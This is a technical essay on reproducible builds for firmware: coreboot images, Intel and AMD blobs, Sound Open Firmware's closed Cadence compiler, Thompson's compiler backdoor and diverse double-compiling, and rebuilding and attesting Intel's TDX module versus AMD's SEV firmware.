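PC Engines gave its customers prebuilt firmware images for its apu router boards, which they could compare with a rebuild. The firmware company 3mdeb, which maintained those images, described in 2019 how it made them reproducible. It had to remove three faults, each of which hid the next.

The first was in an older branch of coreboot that some releases still used. That branch no longer recorded the compilation time, but it saved the domain, host and user names in the configuration file inside the image. No code read those names. 3mdeb compiled the firmware in a Docker container, an isolated environment that gives every developer the same tools. Docker assigned a new random host name each time the container started, so every image was different. The newer branch of coreboot didn't save the names.

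After fixing this, 3mdeb still got a different hash each time. It compared the files in the archive and found that only iPXE changed. The cause was an overridable variable in iPXE's build, so 3mdeb set it to a fixed value. Consecutive builds were then identical.

The images still weren't reproducible, because the build fetched some payloads from the master branch, which programmers keep changing. Two builds on the same afternoon would match, but a build a month later might contain a different payload. A double build would therefore almost certainly have missed this fault, just as Debian-style double builds would have missed the changing Certbot script in Arch Linux. 3mdeb replaced each branch with a specific commit, which always identifies the same version of the source. It expected that people would still be able to rebuild its releases a couple of years later.

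### Dasharo: a released laptop image and a local build

3mdeb also publishes Dasharo, its coreboot distribution. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* explains how to compare a released image with a local build for the NV4x, a laptop with a 12th-generation Intel processor sold by the Dutch company NovaCustom. The reader downloads the released image of version 1.7.2, builds the same version from source and calculates the SHA-256 hash of both files. The released image's hash begins with `00b63383` and the local build's with `c8beae48`.

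The guide's next step is to run romscope, a tool that Dasharo's developers wrote for images with embedded signatures. It splits both images into parts and compares them one by one. Only two regions differ, `VBLOCK_A` and `GBB`. Both belong to vboot, Google's system for checking firmware signatures at start-up. `VBLOCK_A` contains the signature for one copy of the firmware, and `GBB` contains the public key at the top of the chain of signatures. romscope reports that the files match and that the images were "likely signed using different Vboot keys". Different keys are expected, since only 3mdeb has the private key for its releases.

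Readers who accept this conclusion without reading romscope's source have to trust that the tool, which comes from the same company as the firmware, splits the images correctly and ignores nothing important.

A reader can avoid most of this trust by using cbfstool, which can copy a whole region from one image into another. The reader could copy `VBLOCK_A` and `GBB` from the released image into the local build and calculate its hash again. If the new hash matches that of the released image, every byte outside those two regions was the same. Linux distributions can do something similar for the kernel by publishing detached signatures and attaching them to rebuilt modules.

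The reader must also assume that a difference in the two regions is harmless, which is probably true for the code in this release. But the key in `GBB` determines whose signature the laptop accepts, so anyone with 3mdeb's private key could sign a different image that would pass the same check at start-up. Comparing version 1.7.2 doesn't protect against a bad version 1.7.3, which someone would have to rebuild and compare separately.

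Finally, the image contains binary blobs, which the reader copied rather than compiled. A 12th-generation Intel processor needs Intel's closed code to set up its memory, and Dasharo's developers did not compile that code either.

romscope has a second use, which calls for more judgement. Developers may want to show that a final release behaves like the release candidate they tested, although the version number has changed. The tool then produces a report of the differences in each stage. In Dasharo's example, these include the version strings and build dates, memory addresses that moved, probably because one string was longer, and a block of code that shifted by a few lines without changing. The developers have to decide for themselves that none of this affects what the firmware does.

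### Intel's blobs

Intel's Firmware Support Package (FSP) sets up the processor, the memory controller and the chipset. coreboot calls it during start-up and passes it settings for the board. Intel describes the FSP as a pre-compiled binary that firmware developers can use "without exposing Intel's intellectual property". Outsiders can download the binary for many processors, but they can't rebuild it because Intel doesn't publish the source. coreboot's *Intel Firmware Support Package (FSP)-specific documentation* includes its own list of FSP bugs, explaining that Intel "doesn't even list known bugs".

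Memory training is probably the hardest part of the FSP to replace. Signals between the processor and the memory chips arrive at slightly different times depending on the length of the wires, the type of memory module and the temperature. The training code tries many timings for each group of wires and keeps those that work reliably. To write such code, a developer needs to know in detail how the memory controller works, and manufacturers seldom publish that information.

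coreboot does have its own open memory code for two Intel generations, Sandy Bridge (2011) and Ivy Bridge (2012). An Asus board from this period, mentioned in the abuild manual, uses the open code by default but can use Intel's binary instead. For the next generation, Haswell, Libreboot has a build script that downloads Intel's memory code as a separate binary, even though Libreboot is a coreboot distribution that tries to avoid blobs. In later processors, this code is part of the FSP.

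The Management Engine is a small computer inside Intel's chipsets, with its own processor and firmware. The firmware is usually stored in the same flash chip as coreboot. The Management Engine takes part in starting the main computer and, on many business laptops, lets administrators control the machine remotely. Its firmware contains many programs, and Intel publishes no source for them. Intel also signs the firmware, and the chipset checks the signature, so even someone who obtained the source and rebuilt it exactly would need Intel's signature to run the result.

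coreboot doesn't replace the Management Engine's firmware. Libreboot's script fetches it as another binary, along with the flash descriptor, which tells the chipset how the flash chip is divided up, and on some boards the settings for the network port. The same script has a branch for laptops with Intel's GM45 chipset, from 2008, which need no blobs at all. For those old machines, a rebuilder can compile the whole image.

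### AMD's blobs

AMD's counterpart to the FSP is AGESA. It sets up memory, configures parts of the processor whose design AMD keeps secret, and helps produce the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. AMD once released AGESA as open source but later published only compiled binaries. According to the coreboot project, its code contains both open versions of AGESA and closed binaries compiled from it.

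In AMD's newer processors, part of this work has moved to the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small Arm processor that sits on the same chip as the main cores and starts before them. coreboot's *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide* explains that AGESA's boot loaders run on the PSP and set up the memory before the PSP lets the main cores start. The memory therefore already works when coreboot's romstage starts. For further details of the boot loader files, the guide refers developers to AMD documents available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

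3mdeb's *AMD PSP blob analysis on Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Turin system* (2025) shows how much coreboot developers depend on these files. 3mdeb was porting coreboot to a Gigabyte server board for Turin, then AMD's newest server processors. AMD had published a set of PSP files for Turin, but with them the PSP never released the main cores, so coreboot's first instruction didn't run.

The engineer, Michał Żygowski, compared the coreboot image with Gigabyte's. Gigabyte's four directories of PSP and BIOS files had 160 entries and coreboot's had 107, although some files appear more than once. The board started after he added the missing files from Gigabyte's image and replaced AMD's published files with Gigabyte's versions. He then went back to AMD's published files, with the other errors corrected, and the board again failed to start.

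The files AMD had published had a different root key from those in Gigabyte's image. Żygowski first suspected that Gigabyte had created its own key. To check, he built an image with the latest files from a package that AMD gives only to its partners. Those files had the same key as Gigabyte's, and the board started. His best guess is that the published files were signed with a key for pre-production processors. He reported the problem to AMD.

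For a while, anyone could build coreboot for this server from public files, and two people who did so might well have obtained identical images, but neither image would have started the server. Only AMD's partners could build an image that would. In February 2026, 3mdeb's *New adventure* (2026) reported that 3mdeb was keeping the working files for Turin, and for a family of desktop processors called Phoenix, in a private repository and was still discussing with AMD the terms on which it could publish them.

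Many of the PSP files, including the boot loader, are encrypted as well as signed. An outsider can disassemble an unencrypted closed blob and slowly work out what it does, but needs the key to do this with an encrypted file. AMD has published the source of one part, the firmware for its SEV confidential-computing feature, but not of the boot loaders that set up memory.

### How far openSIL has replaced AGESA

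AMD started openSIL to provide open-source code for setting up its processors. The code is meant to work in both coreboot and EDK II, the open-source basis of most commercial PC firmware. If AMD completes openSIL, it will replace the part of AGESA that runs on the main cores.

By February 2026, coreboot included proof-of-concept versions for two generations of server processor, Genoa and Turin. Support for Phoenix was less advanced. The laptop version still relied on a closed AMD binary, and the openSIL version was a stub, a set of empty functions that let developers check whether the surrounding code compiles. The public test of November 2026 doesn't show whether support has improved since, because its list includes no images for AMD's reference boards or Gigabyte's servers.

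3mdeb's first attempt to start a Phoenix desktop board, an MSI PRO B850-P, failed because coreboot had only a stub that does nothing in place of openSIL. With the PSP files in place, coreboot ran through the bootblock and romstage and reached the ramstage, where it stopped because the other processor cores didn't respond. openSIL has to wake those cores by sending a command to the chip's power-management controller.

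The ramstage runs from main memory, which the closed boot loaders on the PSP had already set up before any openSIL code existed for this board. A finished openSIL would let rebuilders compile the code that starts the cores and configures much of the rest of the chip. That could greatly increase the share of an AMD computer's image that they compile, but they would still have to copy the encrypted files that run first, and memory training would stay in the closed boot loaders.

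### Boot Guard and running one's own build

Some computers won't run a coreboot image built by their owner, even if the owner has every blob. Intel Boot Guard checks the signature on the first part of the firmware. On computers that enforce this check, the manufacturer has permanently stored a fingerprint of its public key in the chipset. The owner can't change that fingerprint, so coreboot can't start unless the manufacturer signs it.

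AMD's PSP can perform a similar check. The *Unofficial (Simplified) Libreboot Documentation* warns that this makes replacement firmware impossible on some boards, but it bases its prediction of how many manufacturers would use the feature on what it calls anecdotal reports. 3mdeb looked for signs of the feature before working on the MSI board, and it improved its tool for analysing AMD images partly to find out whether a manufacturer could lock a board to its own keys.

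An owner can verify a reproducible image despite Boot Guard. If the manufacturer publishes the source and the signature, the owner can rebuild the code, attach the signature and get exactly the file the manufacturer ships, which the processor will accept. But the owner can't change that file, for example to correct a fault in the source or to leave out a network driver they don't trust.

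## Sound Open Firmware: a licensed compiler and the vendor's key

Unlike the closed parts of a coreboot image, Sound Open Firmware (SOF) has source code that anyone can read and compile. But an outsider who compiles it is unlikely to reproduce the file that runs on a typical Intel laptop, because Intel builds that file with a compiler that outsiders have to buy and signs it with a secret key.

SOF runs on digital signal processors (DSPs), small processors inside a larger chip that filter and play sound so the main cores don't have to. Intel publishes its audio DSP firmware through SOF, which also supports chips from AMD and NXP.

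### From source code to a laptop

Current versions of SOF run on Zephyr, a small open-source operating system for embedded devices. Sound Open Firmware's *Build SOF with Zephyr* explains how to build an image for Tiger Lake, a generation of Intel laptop processors from 2020:

1. A tool called west downloads SOF, Zephyr and their dependencies, in the versions that a file in SOF's source specifies.
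2. The compiler turns the source into an `.elf` file.
3. A tool called rimage adds manifests, which describe the image's contents, then signs the result and writes it to a `.ri` file.
4. The user copies the `.ri` file to a folder under `/lib/firmware` and restarts the computer. The Linux driver then loads the file into the DSP's memory.

Intel's audio DSPs have run only signed code since the Skylake generation of 2015. The guide's signing step uses a community key whose private half is in SOF's public repository, so anyone can sign with it. According to Sound Open Firmware's *Code Signing and Intel SOF Binaries*, recent Intel Chromebooks and some development boards accept this key. Most other manufacturers' devices require Intel's production key, so only Intel can sign firmware for them. The owner of such a laptop can complete the first three steps, but the DSP will reject the image.

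### Which compiler built which file

Intel's audio DSPs use Xtensa, a processor design from Cadence. Chip makers can add instructions to it, so each variant needs a matching toolchain. The Zephyr project supplies one based on GCC, while Cadence sells its own. Sound Open Firmware's *Introduction to the SOF Project* describes Cadence's compilers as combining an open-source front end, which reads the C code, with a closed back end, which generates the machine code.

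Companies pay for Cadence's compiler mainly because it produces faster code. Many of these DSPs have an instruction set called HiFi that can process several audio samples at once. Cadence's compiler supports HiFi and GCC doesn't, so SOF's source contains two versions of some routines, and each compiler translates a different one. An example in Sound Open Firmware's *Build SOF with a 3rd Party Toolchain* selects a HiFi version of an audio filter for Cadence's compiler and a plain C version for GCC.

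Kysela (2019), in *Signed firmware availability for kbl/cnl*, compared Intel's signed files with images built from the same release of the source. For Apollo Lake processors, Intel's file was 270,336 bytes and Kysela's was 167,936. Pierre-Louis Bossart of Intel replied that Intel typically compiles production firmware with Cadence's tools, which its partners can obtain but the public can't. Bossart expected the HiFi code to change the size, but thought 100 kilobytes seemed a lot.

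| File | Compiler | Signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Intel-signed file in a release | Cadence's, typically | Intel's production key |
| Community file in the same release | probably Cadence's | public community key |
| Outsider's build from the public guide | GCC, from Zephyr | public community key |

The middle row is an inference from SOF's release procedure, which checks that the Intel-signed and community files contain the same code. A community file compiled with GCC would fail that check.

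Users can also check the Linux kernel log, where the driver prints the compiler name and version that the firmware reports. This is useful but not conclusive, since an older version of SOF reported Cadence's compiler even when GCC had built it.

### Dates and random salt

SOF's developers have worked on reproducible builds since at least 2021. Their script, Intel's *test repro build* (2021), compiles the Tiger Lake firmware twice and compares the results. The second build runs in a different source directory, with a file system that shuffles directory listings. The script also sets one build's time zone to Midway and the other's to Kiritimati, which are 25 hours apart, so the two builds always have different dates.

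The script avoids one common problem by leaving out debugging information, which can contain file paths. The signature is a harder problem because rimage includes the current date in it and, for Tiger Lake and later chips, a salt, which is a random value that changes each time. For those chips, two people can therefore compile identical code, sign it on the same day with the community key, whose private half is published, and still get different files.

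The test compares the `.elf` files and a separate file called `reproducible.ri`, and skips the ordinary signed images. It can check builds from either compiler.

When the firmware has started, it sends the driver a message with fields for a build number, date and time, which can differ between rebuilds too. The message also contains a hash of the source code, which stays the same in every rebuild and lets developers find the right debugging file.

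### Comparing Intel's signed files with the community files

Before each release, SOF's developers run a script that compares the Intel-signed images with the community ones, as Sound Open Firmware's *How to make a new release* instructs. The two sets seem to come from separate builds. For version 1.9.3, for example, the project's automated system built the community files, and Sound Open Firmware's *sof v2.0* credits a developer called Michal with supplying the signed ones.

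In December 2025, Kai Vehmanen of Intel, posting as kv2019i in *sof 2.14 binaries for Intel platforms* (2025), reported that the check had found five mismatches across three recent processor families. Vehmanen replaced the community files with version 2.14.1 and later added a new set of signed files. The standard images then passed, but a variant called "openmodules" still didn't match for two of the families. Vehmanen added an exception to the test for that variant, and the project merged the files the same day. Nobody in the discussion gave the cause, so users of those two images can't tell whether the differences are harmless or serious.

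For the other images, anyone can download both files and check, without Cadence's compiler, that the one signed with Intel's secret key contains the same code as the one signed with the publicly available key. This would expose any code added only to the Intel-signed file. It can't show that either file was built from the source, because Intel or the project's own system built both.

A licensee could make that link by compiling the source and comparing the result with either file. As with signed kernel modules, the licensee could copy the published signature into the new build. Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* gives F-Droid, an Android app store, as another example. If the licensee's code were identical to Intel's, adding Intel's manifests and signature should reproduce Intel's file exactly, and an ordinary laptop would run it.

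### How distributions package the files

SOF's developers publish built images in the sof-bin repository, and distributions package those. Debian's *firmware-sof-signed* contains "pre-built and signed binaries" and is in non-free-firmware, although SOF's source has a permissive open-source licence. Red Hat's alsa-sof-firmware package uses the same releases. The install script in sof-bin only copies files, so rebuilding Debian's package verifies only that the files were copied correctly, as with the blobs from linux-firmware.

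Debian could compile SOF with GCC, as it compiles the firmware for two Atheros Wi-Fi chips. But most Intel laptops would reject the result because it lacked Intel's signature. On the machines that accepted it, audio processing would probably be slower.

### What a compiler licence can prevent

Price is the most obvious obstacle. The Zephyr Project's *Intel ADSP cAVS and ACE* assumes that users of Cadence's toolchain have bought both the compiler and the files for their particular chip. A large company can afford them, but a volunteer who wants to check one laptop probably won't buy them.

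The terms of a compiler's licence can matter more than its price. The maker could allow customers to use the compiler only to develop software for certain chips, which might rule out auditing another company's firmware. It could also forbid them to publish their results. Oracle's database licences, for example, have long barred customers from publishing benchmarks without permission. A rebuilder who can't publish a hash can reassure only their own employer.

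Rebuilders also need the right version of the compiler. Vehmanen said in 2024 that Intel chooses a Cadence version when it makes a platform public and keeps it until the platform's end of life. Andy Ross of Google, posting as andyross in *scripts/xtensa-build-zephyr.py*, complained that Tiger Lake still used seven-year-old tools. If Cadence stopped supplying that version, a new customer couldn't repeat the build. Ross added that licences don't transfer between companies, so each company buys something slightly different, and that Cadence has sometimes reissued a toolchain for the same hardware. Two paying customers may therefore have different compilers.

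Finally, Cadence's tools use a licence manager, FlexLM, and Zephyr Project's *Cadence Tensilica Xtensa C/C++ Compiler (XCC)* tells users to obtain a licence or access to a remote licensing server. Anyone who wants to repeat a build ten years later therefore needs a valid licence as well as a copy of the compiler, which can stop working if the licence expires or somebody switches off the server.

### Closed compilers that give different results

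A closed compiler doesn't prevent reproducible builds if it is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. A licensee can then check a published file against its source.

If the compiler isn't deterministic, two builds of the same source can differ even when no one has tampered with either. The compiler might, for instance, give internal labels random names or order data by its memory address. An outside developer could find and fix such a fault in GCC, but a Cadence customer can only work around it or ask Cadence to correct it. A corrected compiler is a new version, which may change the rest of the output.

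Ross vaguely remembered that a small compiler bug had hindered SOF developers' work on deterministic builds, and that the response was basically "Why don't you just upgrade?" But another developer recalled that the firmware had apparently stopped booting after an attempt to use newer tools for Tiger Lake, although a separate fault in rimage might have been responsible.

Cadence's compiler seems deterministic enough in practice, since most of Intel's signed images match the community ones. But both sets come from build systems that Intel's developers control closely. A build by an independent licensee on a different computer would be a better test.

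### Thompson's compiler backdoor

Even a perfect match assumes that the compiler is honest. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in nobody's source code:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the login program and adds a secret password while compiling it. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
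2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into any new compiler that it builds.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker restores the compiler's original source.

All the source code is now clean. But whenever someone compiles the clean compiler source with the official binary, the new compiler contains both changes again, and it adds the secret password to every login program it compiles.

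As with Linux packages, rebuilding with the same compiler doesn't reveal the backdoor. With a closed-source compiler, the attacker can skip steps 2 and 4, which only hide the change from people who read the compiler's source. Someone inside the company, or an intruder in its network, could leave the malicious code in the source, and customers would never see it.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler that the tester trusts not to contain the same backdoor. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary, S is its published source, and T is the trusted compiler. In the simplest case, A's makers produced it by compiling S with an earlier copy of A.

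1. The tester compiles S with A and checks that the result is identical to A. This shows that the compiler can reproduce itself and that the tester has the right source and settings.
2. The tester compiles S with T. The result, B, is also a working version of the suspect compiler. Its machine code differs from A's, because T translates C in its own way, but B should behave as S specifies.
3. The tester compiles S again, this time with B, and gets C.
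4. The tester compares C with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are two translations of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same source, and C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, T presumably doesn't add it to B, so B doesn't add it to C, and C differs from A.

T must compile S correctly and must not contain a matching backdoor, but it can be closed source and have bugs. In his dissertation, Wheeler tested a version of GCC with Intel's closed-source C compiler as T. Even after a successful test, the tester still has to read S.

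The tester compiles S in each of the first three steps, so nobody can run this test on Cadence's compiler without its complete source. The open front end isn't enough, because the closed back end generates the machine code and could add anything to it. Cadence could run the test itself or let an inspector run it under a confidentiality agreement. Compiling SOF with GCC is no substitute, because GCC's output is meant to differ from that of Cadence's compiler.

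### Two licensees who distrust each other

A company that relies on a closed compiler could reply that customers can check each other's builds. Suppose two rival firms each buy Cadence's compiler and compile the same version of SOF on their own computers. If both builds have the same hash as the code in Intel's release, neither firm needs to trust the other's computers or Intel's. People without a licence also get some assurance, because the two firms would be unlikely to conspire.

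This is a good check against tampering with the build by Intel or one of the firms. It doesn't protect against tampering by Cadence, or by someone who has broken into Cadence, because both firms got their compiler from Cadence. If the compiler adds a backdoor to SOF, both firms' builds will contain it, and so will Intel's. Comparing the installed compilers would show whether Cadence had given one customer a special version, but both customers could still have the same bad one.

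The firms could search the compiled firmware for code that has no counterpart in the source. Cadence's toolchain uses the open-source GNU binutils, which include a disassembler, and SOF's repository contains Cadence's changes to binutils. The search might succeed because an image is only about a quarter of a megabyte. However, optimised machine code often looks little like the C it came from, and a backdoor could be a single missing check.

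An open compiler that supports HiFi would help more, because outsiders could rebuild the firmware without a licence and check the compiler with diverse double-compiling. In May 2026, Liam Girdwood of Intel opened a draft that lets developers build SOF with LLVM, the open-source project that includes Clang (lgirdwood, *wip*, 2026). Another contributor added support for HiFi and FLIX, which packs several operations into one instruction. By June, Girdwood could play audio on a test device, but he wanted several more weeks of testing before submitting the compiler changes to LLVM.

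Outsiders could reproduce Intel's releases this way only if Intel built them with the same compiler. If Intel continues to use the same compiler throughout each platform's lifetime, anyone recreating the firmware for a Tiger Lake laptop will still need Cadence's tools from 2017.

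## Intel's TDX module and AMD's SEV firmware: two ways of publishing source

Cloud operators run their customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that can normally read all their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) are meant to prevent this. Both encrypt each virtual machine's memory and rely on the processor maker's code to manage the keys and keep the hypervisor out. Intel's code, the TDX module, runs on the main processor cores in a special mode between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. AMD's SEV firmware runs on the Platform Security Processor (PSP), the small Arm processor that also starts the computer. Customers who don't want to trust the operator have to trust this code instead, and a backdoor in it could expose everything they run.

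Intel publishes source code, signed binaries and build instructions for the TDX module, so that outsiders can recreate the official binaries. AMD published the source of one version of its SEV firmware in 2023, but outsiders apparently can't compile it.

### Rebuilding the TDX module

Intel first released the TDX module's source in August 2022, with instructions for a reproducible build, and did the same for versions 1.0.3 and 1.5 Beta in 2023. Later versions are on GitHub in Intel's *tdx-module* repository. Intel's stated objectives are to have people review the code and to let them "reproduce the official binary". Unlike coreboot's developers, Intel gives rebuilders an official file to compare with, by attaching the signed binary to every release.

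To rebuild a release, an outsider has to:

1. download the source and the build instructions for that exact release, because the instructions can change from one release to the next
2. install the compiler version and other tools that those instructions require
3. obtain the right version of Intel's IPP cryptography library, which the module uses for hashing
4. supply the official build date, build number and update version
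5. compile the module and compare it with Intel's binary

Reproducing a build of the TDX module requires as much care with the IPP library as with the compiler. A developer explained in the Linux kernel mailing list thread *Runtime TDX Module update support* that different versions of the module can use different versions of IPP.

The three values in the fourth step are build parameters that the module stores as metadata. *Reproducibility of MRSEAM for Intel TDX* (a-s-m-asadujjaman, 2024) calls them mandatory for reproducing the module's measurement. Some of them appear in public documents. For example, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, listed "TDX_1.5.05, build 698" among the modules it had tested with Ubuntu 24.10. That entry gives the build number and probably the update version (the final 05), but not the date.

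Canonical's list has four modules for four families of Xeon processor, with build numbers from 698 to 785. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that each module series is for particular processors. The 1.5 series runs on Sapphire Rapids, for example, but Granite Rapids needs 2.0. A customer whose cloud provider uses several generations of server has to rebuild several modules.

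Intel also publishes the source of the two programs that load the module, with instructions for a reproducible build. According to Intel's *TDX loader*, a rebuilder first compiles the persistent loader, which stays in memory to load and update the module. The build of the non-persistent loader then embeds that binary, so if the first build differs from Intel's by a single byte, the second won't match either.

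### Comparing the rebuilt module with a running server

The persistent loader copies the TDX module into protected memory, hashes it, and checks the hash against a signature structure that Intel supplies with the module. It then records the module's identity in the processor's measurement registers. Because the signature structure is separate from the module, a rebuilder can get the right hash without Intel's private key.

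The customer can obtain the recorded hash, called MRSEAM, through attestation:

1. The virtual machine asks the TDX module for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own, typically a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The module returns a report containing MRSEAM and the virtual machine's own measurements. At this stage, only software on the same machine can verify it.
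3. The Quoting Enclave, an Intel program running in a protected region of the processor, checks the report and signs a version that outsiders can verify.
4. The customer checks this signature against Intel's certificates and compares MRSEAM with the hash of the rebuilt module.

If the two hashes match, the customer knows which source the server's TDX module was built from, provided that the processor, the loaders and the Quoting Enclave can be trusted. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that the report also contains a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a vulnerability. Customers can use that number to reject outdated modules, but many different binaries could share it.

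The comparison has to be repeatable, because the operator can replace the module while virtual machines are running. The report has separate fields for the security version when the virtual machine started and the current one. If the operator replaces the module while setting up a virtual machine, that virtual machine's hash may come out wrong and cause a false alarm, because the old and new modules can contain versions of IPP that store an unfinished hash differently. In the kernel discussion, a developer said in October 2025 that Intel had not fixed this.

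No outsider seems to have published an account of reproducing a TDX module. Wilde and colleagues tried to rebuild 27 projects, but the module wasn't among them. The only TDX project they tried was Secret Network's virtual machine, which runs on top of the module. Two of its five measurements matched the official release, and three didn't, for unknown reasons. Intel's instructions may well work, but the evidence that they do comes from Intel.

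### A build date that Azure's customers couldn't find

On 11 November 2024, the user who had described the compilation date, build number and update version as mandatory parameters asked on Microsoft's support forum how to find them for the TDX modules that Azure used (Asadujjaman, 2024, *Intel TDX module build parameters*).

A moderator replied within hours but provided none of the three. The moderator suggested looking at the module's attributes and listed several fields from Azure's attestation results, including the date Azure issued the result, the version number of the result's format, and the module's security version number.

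Asadujjaman had already checked from inside a TDX virtual machine that the module doesn't reveal the three values, and had asked on GitHub why Intel designed it that way. Nobody had replied by the end of January 2025. The host machine's operator can read the module's version from Linux, so Microsoft was in a much better position than its customer to find out the version.

If the customer had everything except the date, the rebuilt module's hash still wouldn't match MRSEAM, and the customer couldn't tell whether the date was wrong, the compiler was wrong, or Azure was running altered code.

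Reading the three values from inside the virtual machine is probably not the only certain way to learn them, although Asadujjaman wrote that it was. Intel publishes the signed binary of each release, so a customer can hash them all and look for one that matches MRSEAM. Since the three values affect the hash, they must be in that binary, and the customer can extract them and rebuild the module. If the operator uses a module that Intel hasn't published, the customer could still guess the values. Trying every date in a year takes 365 builds if the date is the only unknown and doesn't include a time of day. If the build number is also unknown and lies between 1 and 1,000, it takes 365,000. A match would confirm the guess, but failing to find one wouldn't rule out any of the other explanations for the mismatch.

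This kind of guessing doesn't work for every parameter. Wilde and colleagues compiled version 5.0.6 of CCF, the Microsoft framework behind Azure's Confidential Ledger service, and got the wrong measurement because they didn't know that Microsoft's build system had compiled it in the directory `/_w/CCF`. Few outsiders would have guessed that directory, but the developers told the researchers, who then reproduced the measurement. MarbleRun, another project in the study, also became reproducible once its developers disclosed their build configuration. For the newer version of CCF, which runs on AMD's processors, Microsoft documented the build well enough that the researchers needed no help.

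The manufacturer can publish such values with very little effort. Intel could list the date, build number and update version next to the hash of every module, and cloud operators could say which modules they use.

### AMD's release of one version

On 30 August 2023, AMD (2023) announced that it had published the source code for SEV. It said customers could now thoroughly review the technology behind confidential virtual machines at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The code corresponds to firmware version 1.55.25 for Genoa, the fourth generation of AMD's EPYC server processors.

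AMD's licence for the SEV firmware source is more restrictive than an open-source licence, although Phoronix's *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* described the release as open source. ScanCode LicenseDB's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) Firmware License* classifies it as "Free Restricted". AMD offers the code so that people can assess it and doesn't accept contributions, so an outsider who found a stray timestamp in the build couldn't submit a fix.

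The more basic problem is that AMD's SEV source apparently doesn't compile. In a September 2025 Hacker News discussion of 3mdeb's analysis of AMD's closed files for a Gigabyte server, one programmer wrote that the source "doesn't build" and, as far as they remembered, lacks the code for some service calls. Another pointed out that it covers only one of perhaps 30 or 40 applications.

These comments agree with what researchers know about the PSP, though anonymous comments from memory are weak evidence. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the SEV firmware runs without special privileges and uses supervisor calls to have a privileged boot loader carry out sensitive operations. These are probably the service calls that the commenter meant. AMD's release shows the SEV firmware requesting an operation, but may not show what the boot loader does in response.

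AMD also doesn't appear to have kept the source up to date. A 2024 copy of its repository still named only version 1.55.25 and contained no releases, and the commenters in 2025 were discussing the same repository. But AMD does update the firmware. Debian's records show that it sent new SEV binaries for three processor ranges to linux-firmware in February 2022 alone. Operators should install security updates, so source for a single version quickly loses its value to customers.

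Even with the complete source, outsiders might have no readable binary to compare with their own build. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) found that AMD encrypts the SEV firmware on its third-generation EPYC processors, codenamed Milan. If the firmware for the next generation, Genoa, is also encrypted, outsiders would need AMD to publish an unencrypted copy, or its hash, to check their build.

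### Version numbers in AMD's attestation reports

Even if a customer managed to rebuild AMD's firmware, they could not compare its hash with one in AMD's attestation report. The report contains a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory, but it identifies the firmware only by version and has no counterpart to Intel's MRSEAM.

AMD protects the version numbers with cryptography. Shen and Qin describe four layers of trusted code on Milan: the boot ROM, the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. The boot ROM can't change after manufacture, and each of the others has a security version number from 0 to 255. The chip derives the key that signs its reports from a secret seed and these numbers. For each layer, it starts with a seed for version 255 and hashes it once for every step down, so the seed for version 10 is the hash of the seed for version 11. Newer firmware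 can therefore calculate an older version's seed, but older firmware can't reverse the hash to impersonate a newer version.

This design is meant to prove that a chip runs AMD-signed firmware of a given version. Shen and Qin broke it on Milan by extracting the original seed, which lets an attacker forge valid reports for any version. But even a secure design of this kind can't link the firmware to its source. If AMD signed two different binaries with the same version numbers, a report couldn't show which one was running.

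AMD's customers can therefore check only that the SEV firmware is authentic. A speaker at FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, said that attestation can show no more than this without reproducible builds. Intel's customers can check more than this for the TDX module, but someone has to rebuild it first.

### What Google's reviewers found

Both companies have also shown their source privately to engineers at Google, which rents out virtual machines protected by SEV and TDX. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) covers the code on AMD's PSP. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes an examination of the first version of the TDX module and its loaders, done before Intel put them on the market. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*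 (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) covers a later version of the module, to which Intel had added 34,862 lines of code.

| Review | Code examined | Machines to test on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | PSP firmware for Milan | yes | 19 issues |
| Aktas and colleagues | TDX 1.0, before release | no | 10 security issues |
| Swidowski and colleagues | TDX 1.5, in use | yes | 5 vulnerabilities, plus lesser bugs |

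The count of 19 comes from a summary by Forshaw (2022), who adds that AMD had fixed all of them. The totals don't show which product is safer, because the reviewers had different amounts of time, access and code.

Google's engineers had access to AMD's source, so they could test the firmware as well as read it. They adapted its cryptographic code to run on an ordinary PC, replacing calls to AMD's special hardware with stand-ins, and compiled it with a tool that detects memory errors. When they ran a standard test of signature checking, a function from the privileged boot loader wrote 24 bytes past the end of a data structure. AMD's public release a year later covered the SEV application, so its readers probably couldn't have found that bug. If the released code doesn't compile, they can't test it this way either.

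The engineers also found a way for a malicious hypervisor to read a customer's memory. The SEV firmware kept intermediate results in a shared 20-kilobyte buffer and didn't clear it between commands. One command could include leftover bytes from this buffer when calculating an authentication code. An attacker could arrange for one unknown byte to sit beside 15 known ones, try each of the 256 possible values until the code matched, and then move on to the next byte.

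Aktas and colleagues had no TDX machines, so they worked from source code and design documents. Over nine months they listed 81 possible lines of attack. The most serious bug was in a loader, which handled interrupts incorrectly as it returned control to untrusted software. The bug let untrusted code run with the loader's privileges and compromise every protected virtual machine. Intel fixed it before launch. It also published the source of the components the team had reviewed, so others could continue the work.

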